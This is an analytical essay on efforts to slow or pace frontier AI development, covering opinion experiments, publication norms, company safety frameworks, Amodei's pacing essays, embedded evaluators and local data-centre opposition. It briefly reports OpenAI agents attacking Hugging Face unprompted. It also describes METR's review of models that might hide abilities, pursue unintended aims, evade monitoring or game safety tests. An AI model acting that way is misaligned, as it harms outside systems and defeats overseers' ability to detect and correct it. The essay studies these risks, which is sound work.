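Surveys measure what people think about AI, but not what would change their minds. To study that, researchers run survey experiments, in which they show different messages to different groups and compare their answers. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, a difference larger than chance would explain can be attributed to the messages.

Some critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about them but didn't reduce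 concern about present harms. In every group, people were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophic risks.

This is good evidence against one version of the complaint. But survey respondents can say they are very concerned about as many risks as they like, while legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited space on the front page, so warnings about extinction might still crowd out other problems there. Participants also answered soon after reading a few headlines, so the experiments can't show how long the extra concern lasted. Outside AI, at least, some persuasion does last. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018) found that newspaper opinion articles, a much stronger treatment than headlines, moved readers about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the effect was still there a month later.

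*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), by Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff, measured what politicians did when they received emails from an AI policy organisation. The organisation emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information and some only described the organisation. Legislators or their staff opened more of the links in the emails with stories or expert information, and stories worked about as well as expert information. Opening a link is only a small step towards a law, but it is an action by people who vote on laws, or by their staff.

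### Party cues

People often take their views on unfamiliar issues from the party they support. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) tested this on 24 American policy issues with 4,531 participants. Some read an argument for one side, some learned that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the other side, and some got both. The leader's position often changed people's views more than the argument did. But the argument was about as persuasive to people who knew their leader disagreed with it as to those who weren't told.

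If AI is similar, Trump's opposition to a slowdown should make Republicans less supportive of one but still open to arguments for it. The September AP-NORC poll is consistent with this. Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to say that AI is moving too fast, but about half still said so. Opinion has also shifted as one would expect from party cues. Rutgers University found that in late 2024, when Biden was president, 56% of Democrats had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans. Two years later, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans were.

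However, a trend doesn't show its cause. Democrats may have reacted to the Trump administration's closeness to AI companies, or to news about jobs and the environment that would have worried them under any president. The difference matters to campaigners because, if cues are the main cause, a single prominent Republican who supported pacing might shift more opinion than a large advertising campaign, but a slowdown could also become a Democratic cause and lose its current Republican supporters.

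### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

Most people who answer a poll on AI have thought about the question for only a few seconds. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers again. Organisers often give the same questionnaires to a control group that doesn't deliberate, so they can separate the effect of discussion from the effect of the news.

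In October 2023, Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford and Meta held a deliberative poll on generative AI with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants accepted chatbots that behave like humans or draw on past conversations, so long as users know about it. This answer is more useful than a yes or no because it includes the condition on which people would agree. But the agenda was limited to how chatbots should behave, and participants didn't decide whether Meta should build more powerful models, or how fast. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 narrowed their agenda in much the same way, though their meeting was about their own work.

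Anthropic came closer to letting the public change a model. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules, and it showed less social bias than a comparison model and performed about as well. In 2024 the company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its commercial Claude models. Participants voted online on one another's proposals without discussing them face to face, and Anthropic decided what to adopt.

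Governments have also held such meetings. In 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union, 60 randomly chosen residents spent three weekends discussing what the EU should do about AI. They presented non-binding recommendations.

Informed discussion can have lasting effects. Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters together in 2019 to discuss national issues, and about a year later the participants' voting intentions still differed from those of a control group. But a few hundred people can't change the result of a national election by themselves, so an assembly needs another way to influence policy. In Ireland, the recommendations of a citizens' assembly on abortion went to a parliamentary committee and then, in 2018, to a referendum that changed the constitution. The assembly that Landemore proposes for frontier AI would be independent, which would protect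 its agenda, but some companies or governments would still have to agree beforehand to act on its decisions.

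## Professional norms among AI researchers and companies

A citizens' assembly on AI needs a company or a government to carry out its advice, but the people who build AI can turn down a project or postpone a training run themselves. They have done both since 2018. It is less clear whether the work then stopped or went to somebody else, and whether researchers keep to a norm once following it puts them at a disadvantage.

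### Publication norms since GPT-2

Computer scientists usually publish their methods and often their programs. In February 2019 OpenAI departed from this custom with GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs of English. It released a version about a twelfth the size of the full model and withheld the larger versions because it feared people would use them to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI called this staged release an experiment and hoped other laboratories would start discussing what they should publish.

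Researchers at Cornell University helped assess the danger of GPT-2 by asking people to rate the credibility of news stories it had written. On a ten-point scale, stories from the May version scored 6.07, those from the August version 6.72 and those from the full model 6.91. The August version could therefore mislead people nearly as well as the full model, so withholding the full model until November protected people very little. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean either that the delay had worked or that the fear had been exaggerated.

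Other people could also rebuild the model, so it would stay secret only if all of them chose not to release it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to release a copy that summer but decided against it after talking to OpenAI. In August two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of the full version, which they had trained with about $50,000 of free cloud computing.

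AI companies continued to publish less after the worry about GPT-2 faded. OpenAI sold access to its next model, GPT-3, instead of releasing it, and in 2023 it wouldn't disclose even the size of GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. Withholding a result protects a company's lead, whereas an academic who does it loses credit. The norm of withholding results probably lasted because it suited the companies, and it didn't slow their own research.

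In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to add a statement to every paper about its possible effects on society, good and bad. The organisers rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers and found that authors in some fields and countries were much more willing than others to discuss harms. They thought the conference had given authors too little guidance and too little reason to take the task seriously. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist.

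Researchers wrote their NeurIPS impact statements after they had finished the research. Stanford University stepped in earlier, requiring applicants for grants from its AI institute to describe their project's risks and how they would reduce them. They received no money until a panel was satisfied. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2021) reported that 58% of the applicants who answered a survey said the process had influenced their project's design, though the trial covered only 41 proposals and applicants may have wanted to please their funders. Unlike NeurIPS, Stanford could intervene early and withhold funding, but this approach doesn't reach frontier companies, which don't apply for such grants.

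### The restriction of cryptography findings

Withholding results became a more serious matter once AI models could find weaknesses in encryption, which protects bank transfers, medical records and military messages. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. A Claude model had found the results, which included a new attack and proofs supporting the security of some lattice systems.

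The companies kept other findings private. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found and were adding safeguards to stop the models from helping people develop new attacks. They had told the government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement did not announce a pause.

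The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a foreign laboratory would find the same weakness anyway, a pause in the United States would mostly delay defenders. In 1939, Leó Szilárd's plan for secrecy about nuclear fission failed because one foreign laboratory refused to go along with it.

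Her argument is strongest where replacing the encryption takes a long time. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can usually tell its maker privately and publish after the maker has fixed it, often within three months. Changing an encryption method throughout the world's banks and governments takes years, and an attack is less likely to stay secret that long if several companies have models that could discover it. This is a reason to keep researching defences, but it doesn't settle how much detail about an attack to publish.

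The NSA's motives are also hard to judge from outside, because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. In 1981, after a dispute over academic freedom, a study group that included academics and the NSA's lawyer recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. Open research on cryptography flourished anyway. But scattered academics who wanted to publish wrote those papers, whereas the 2026 findings belong to two companies that also compete for government favour.

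### Project Maven and refusal by staff

Employees can also refuse to build something. In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Most employees learned of it the following spring. About 4,000 signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

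Google's staff clearly changed the company's decision, since leaked emails showed that managers had hoped the business would grow to $250 million a year. But the staff did not stop Maven, because other contractors took over. One was the data company Palantir, which in 2024 won a contract worth up to $480 million for Maven software.

In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons from its AI principles, less than seven years after adopting it. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and another Google executive, James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work with governments. Staff had less power to object by then. Google had dismissed about 50 people in April 2024 after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government.

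In a 2020 study of activism among AI researchers, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University attributed much of their influence to the scarcity of their skills. Companies that compete for a few thousand specialists can't easily ignore them. The researchers' influence may shrink as AI takes over more of their work. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and a strike would disrupt a company less if its AI agents could continue working.

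Staff don't always use their power to slow development. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many owned shares whose value depended on OpenAI's survival. Altman returned within five days. The board had formal authority over the company but couldn't exercise it against nearly the whole workforce.

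### Safety frameworks and broken promises

In safety frameworks, companies try to decide in advance what would make them pause a model's training or release. The company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and periodically tests its models for it. If a model has that capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model or trains it further.

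Anthropic published the first framework for matching safety precautions to AI models' abilities in September 2023, and promised to pause training if its precautions became inadequate for its models' abilities. OpenAI published its own framework in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of their own.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the same period, would have extended the idea to the whole industry. If one company's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its rivals would pause similar work too, and all would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The proposal had four versions: companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, submit to a shared auditor, or be required to pause by law.

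In practice, companies moved the other way and made their promises depend on what their rivals did. Google DeepMind's framework warned that it might not adopt some protections unless others did. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop even if others didn't. Its new policy calls for delay only while the company is ahead, and only until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe or no longer has a lead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping while others pressed ahead wouldn't help anyone. Companies in the two-company race game would behave the same way if each did what it expected the other to do.

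Companies can also change a threshold or a safeguard shortly before it would bind them. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security rules eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under them. After the change, the rules no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Some revisions are sensible, since the early thresholds were guesses about systems that did not yet exist. But when a company benefits from a change it makes to its own rules, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is fixing a mistake or avoiding a constraint.

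In the most systematic study of compliance, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 AI companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping promises they made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on this measure. Companies have good reason not to describe their security in public, so some may have done more than they disclosed. The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, because a company might have tested its models without promising to.

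In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but nobody outside the company could enforce the promise. OpenAI disbanded the team the following May, and journalists reported that month that the team had never received that share.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI companies, in a letter, to pause large training runs for six months. According to Lawfare, tens of thousands of people signed it but no company paused, because none could be sure that the others would follow. Each company may also have believed it was more careful than its competitors and concluded that it should keep going.

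According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to.

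On 28 July employees of several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the list from that day has 1,134 names, and the list later grew to 1,171.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share |
|---|---|---|
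| **Anthropic** | 533 | 47% |
| **OpenAI** | 330 | 29% |
| **Google** | 191 | 17% |
| **Meta** | 62 | 5% |
| **Others** | 18 | 2% |

The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with the head of their company. Google's 191 signatures are weaker evidence of what its staff think, because it employs well over 100,000 people, although most don't work on frontier AI. Almost a quarter of all the signatories withheld their names, perhaps because they expected signing to harm them at work.

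They wanted governments to have mechanisms for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They left open who would decide when to use the mechanisms and how much slowing would be enough. Unlike the biologists who signed the Berg letter in 1974, they did not promise to refuse any work. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop alone.

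Some of them had more power to act than the statement suggests, since a chief executive can delay a training run. Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that by September both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", which ad hoc decisions couldn't provide.

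### Amodei's two essays

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind in September 2026 about how fast AI should be developed. First, AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within six to twelve months. He thought every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

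He had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because researchers could have learned almost nothing about dangerous behaviour from the feeble models of the time. Now, he argued, models were capable enough to study, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
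- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise make such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei said pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and that progress would still seem fast.

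The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, was more specific. It outlined five principles for a federal law and described similar steps Anthropic had already taken. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes and assesses the principles at length.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done or promised |
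|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally | Publishes risk reports |
| **Testing and auditing** | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders | Works with several outside evaluators |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Gave six evaluators access in October |
| **Speed limit** | A wait of 60–90 days before a much stronger model can help improve later ones | Promises 14 days, as an experiment |
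| **Pacing** | No training or release beyond certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety | Delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks |

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, from November to January. It did so to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model pursues the aims its developers intend. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that the company had also paused general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. It had moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following.

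Anthropic gave something up by taking these measures, but most of the evidence for them comes from Anthropic. In the discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is plausible, but it relies on a norm of reporting misconduct, which failed among the scientists who knew about He Jiankui's edited embryos.

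The delays may also matter less than they seem to. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic's researchers continue their other work in the meantime, much as OpenAI's researchers used other models when the company restricted Astra. Eli Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low.

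In the same model, a 14-day wait after every advance would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60–90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide ranges and assume that companies wait after every incremental improvement. They still suggest that waiting after each advance delays automation more than starting pretraining later does, because it interrupts the loop in which each AI model helps to build the next.

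Amodei has a second theory of how one company's restraint could spread, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people do this, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Professional norms would then spread through the job market. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some applicants tell Anthropic what they think it wants to hear. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the field to influence other companies, which pushes everyone to go faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

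### Embedded evaluators and METR's reviews

Without outside checks, others can only trust a company to keep its promise to pace development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders used to see a model only shortly before its release, too late to catch faults that arose much earlier, like those behind the Hugging Face incident. They also couldn't see how a company monitors its own use of the model. Apollo Research hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

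On 15 October Anthropic gave six employees of the testing group METR desks, equipment and access to internal tools. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR could publish its conclusions without a company veto, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic had also announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, in which each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that there is no settled way to pay them.

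Critics doubted that this could work. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, disputed Amodei's comparison to the supervisors who work inside large banks, because the government requires those supervisors and backs them with heavy fines. Karpf predicted that an evaluator who does similar work to Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there. He thought the arrangement looked more like Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after concealing its debts.

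Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

METR's published reviews partly test these objections. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them. Anthropic argued that its models probably couldn't hide strong abilities, that serious hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit any harm.

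The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their main reason for agreeing that the risk was low is worrying, because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable.

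METR wrote this review under older terms. The reviewers saw only the internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR was willing to criticise Anthropic in public even when the company could have stopped it, which counts against the comparison with Enron's auditor. But the critics are right that METR lacked authority, since Anthropic could continue training even if METR said the safety case was weak.

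When evaluators later gained more access to company data, they could publish less of their evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement.

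In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since said that it meets its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and weeks later it announced the 14-day wait. METR's review may have influenced the company, or both may have independently noticed the same acceleration.

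Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, doubts that evaluators yet have firm standards to audit against. An accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may also learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. Giving evaluators access won't solve this by itself, and keeping the evidence secret makes it harder for other scientists to develop better methods.

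### Writing the rules and acting alone

More broadly, Karpf complains that Amodei supports regulation only when it favours Anthropic. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" when an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. Anthropic already does much of what it wants the law to require, and a smaller rival would struggle to match an evaluation programme costing $1 billion. Karpf also pointed out that Amodei's concern hadn't led him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which went ahead in November.

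A leaked draft of a bill from Anthropic strengthened the suspicion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz strongly agreed on both points.

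Not all the proposals favour the leading company. Compulsory audits cost a small company more relative to its size, but having to wait before using new models for research most hurts the company with the strongest models. Amodei would also let the government block a company's internal use of a model, which no firm would request just to burden its competitors. Whether Anthropic's lobbyists defend these two proposals in Congress will be better evidence of its motives than the essay is.

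The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, criticised Anthropic's call in June for an option to pause, but it was more worried about the growing ties between AI companies and American security agencies. The NSA's reported request over cryptography gives that concern some support. If scientists adopt a norm to protect the public, a government could use it to decide privately which research continues.

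Other critics think the plan asks for far too little. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China. Amodei himself puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed.

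Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes it would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay great benefits, including cures for disease. He thinks careful companies can make the risk from AI very small, whereas Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence. Most of their disagreement about speed follows from this technical disagreement. METR's review supports Lifland's view for now, since the reviewers didn't think Anthropic's methods could rule out misalignment even in July's models.

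In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project accepts that it may be good to start with domestic rules, although the group's long-term plan puts an international agreement first. Companies could test waiting periods and inspections at home before diplomats try to write them into a treaty. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small trial of this kind, but OpenAI and Google have not had to join it.

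## Public campaigns, local opposition and elections over AI

Since 2023, citizens have signed open letters, marched, fought building permits and voted over AI, but they can't make OpenAI or Google adopt a waiting period like Anthropic's. They have had the most success against data centres, which are only indirectly connected to the pace of research.

### Four open letters

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published its call for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July.

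No company paused. In April, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. If he had presented this as a response to the letter, campaigners could have claimed a success without the company changing its plans. Many signatories had not expected a pause. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec (2023) interviewed some of the early signatories and found that they mostly wanted to draw attention to how fast the companies were competing.

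In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. The statement didn't require their companies to do anything, so they gave up little by signing.

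Politicians took notice of both texts. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament answered the first letter by calling for a world summit on AI. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced one in June. In September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address. Stanford University's AI Index counted 2,175 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of dozens of countries in 2023, up from 1,247 in 2022.

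It is hard to say how much of this the letters caused. Legislators would have talked more about AI after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 even without the letters, and Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei six days before the extinction statement was published. Von der Leyen's speech is the clearest evidence of the letters' influence because she quoted a sentence from the statement, though quoting it did not itself restrict any company.

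The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 was much more demanding. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* reported that more than 850 public figures were among the first to sign. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, as well as religious leaders and entertainers. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign this one. Six days after the statement appeared, OpenAI announced its plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

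*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, has the broader purpose of keeping humans in charge of AI. It was endorsed by individuals and by an unusual mix of organisations: the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. No change at a frontier company can yet be traced to the declaration. But the coalition may matter more than the text, because unions and churches have members, offices and contacts with legislators, which the scattered signatories of 2023 lacked.

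### Protest groups

Two of the endorsers, Pause AI and ControlAI, exist to campaign against the development of superintelligent AI. Pause AI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and organises volunteers in several countries to hold demonstrations and write to politicians. Its protests have been small. In June 2025, about 60 people staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office. They accused the company of breaking a promise made at the Seoul summit when it released a model before publishing details of its safety tests. In August, about 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter making the same complaint. The complaint concerned a specific promise that outsiders could check, which made it easier for politicians to support than a worldwide halt.

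ControlAI concentrates on lobbying. By December 2025 it had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to back binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. The government had promised a law on such systems in 2024 but had not introduced one. The far larger nuclear freeze movement didn't get what it asked for either.

A smaller American group, Stop AI, blocks the entrances to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested its members several times. In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of a threat from a former member of the group. Stop AI said it had already cut ties with him and warned others about him, but for a while news coverage of the group was about the threat.

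Research on other movements suggests that violence usually reduces support for a cause. Omar Wasow (2020) compared American counties near Black-led protests in the 1960s, using rainfall to separate the effect of the protests from local differences. Peaceful protests raised the Democratic share of the white vote nearby by about two percentage points, while violent ones shifted white voters towards the Republicans. But Brent Simpson and colleagues (2022) found in experiments that people may think better of a moderate group when another group in the same movement destroys property or uses violence.

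That second effect requires the public to tell the groups apart. Few people could say how Stop AI differs from Pause AI, so an attack by anyone associated with either would probably damage both. An attack would also give companies a good reason to keep their locations and staff secret, and make it harder for employees who privately agreed with the protesters to say so.

### Neighbours of data centres

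Far more people have organised against AI data centres. Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI research firm 10a Labs, has published totals for projects that local opponents blocked or delayed.

| Period | Value of projects |
|---|---|
| Two years to early 2025 | $64 billion |
| All of 2025 | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | about $130 billion |

The first figure comes from Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, the second from The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026), and the third from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The last report covers at least 75 projects. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in that quarter.

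These totals exaggerate what opponents have stopped. Only the earliest report separates projects that opponents blocked, worth $18 billion, from those they delayed, worth $46 billion. If the proportions have stayed similar, delays make up more than two-thirds of the later totals too, and some may have been short. A delayed project may also have been waiting for a grid connection. Developers sometimes propose several sites when they need only one, so blocking one site doesn't always stop a data centre from being built.

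Residents who oppose data centres mostly give local reasons. Data Center Watch lists higher electricity bills, water use, noise, falling property values and the loss of green space. One resident quoted by Fortune said that customers pay when a utility upgrades its network for a data centre. As in the Cambridge dispute over recombinant DNA, local objections fit the powers a town has, which cover land use but not superintelligence.

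On 3 November 2026 voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Opponents of development won 40 of them, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026).

| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | Approved |
| Partial bans, such as on large sites only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
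| Non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statements of support | 7 | Rejected |
| Permission for particular sites or terms for a developer | 6 | Rejected |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Rejected |

This lopsided result does not measure national opinion. Many of the 41 measures reached the ballot because people had already organised against a project, and 21 were in Ohio, Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Nine were not legally binding. But the opposition crosses party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said the places that passed restrictions showed little difference between Democrats and Republicans, Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

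The bans can keep the biggest projects out of a town. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. The site where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra needs at least four times that much, assuming each processor uses roughly a kilowatt or more. But companies can build in another town, because a data centre for training can be far from its users and some places want the jobs, investment and property tax. The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* concludes that opposition is starting to affect both where and whether the industry can build, but nobody has yet measured an effect on AI research.

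Local opposition could cost the AI industry billions of dollars and delay its most advanced models by only a few weeks or months. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in hardware grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. If opposition cut that factor to 2, then by a rough calculation effective compute would grow ninefold a year instead of about elevenfold, and a hundredfold increase would take about 25 months instead of 23. Companies short of computing power could also limit the delay by reserving what they had for research and serving fewer customers.

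### The case against slowing down

Some people consider even a short delay a serious loss. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and war. Others stress growth or competition with China, and the Trump administration refused a slowdown because of that competition. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

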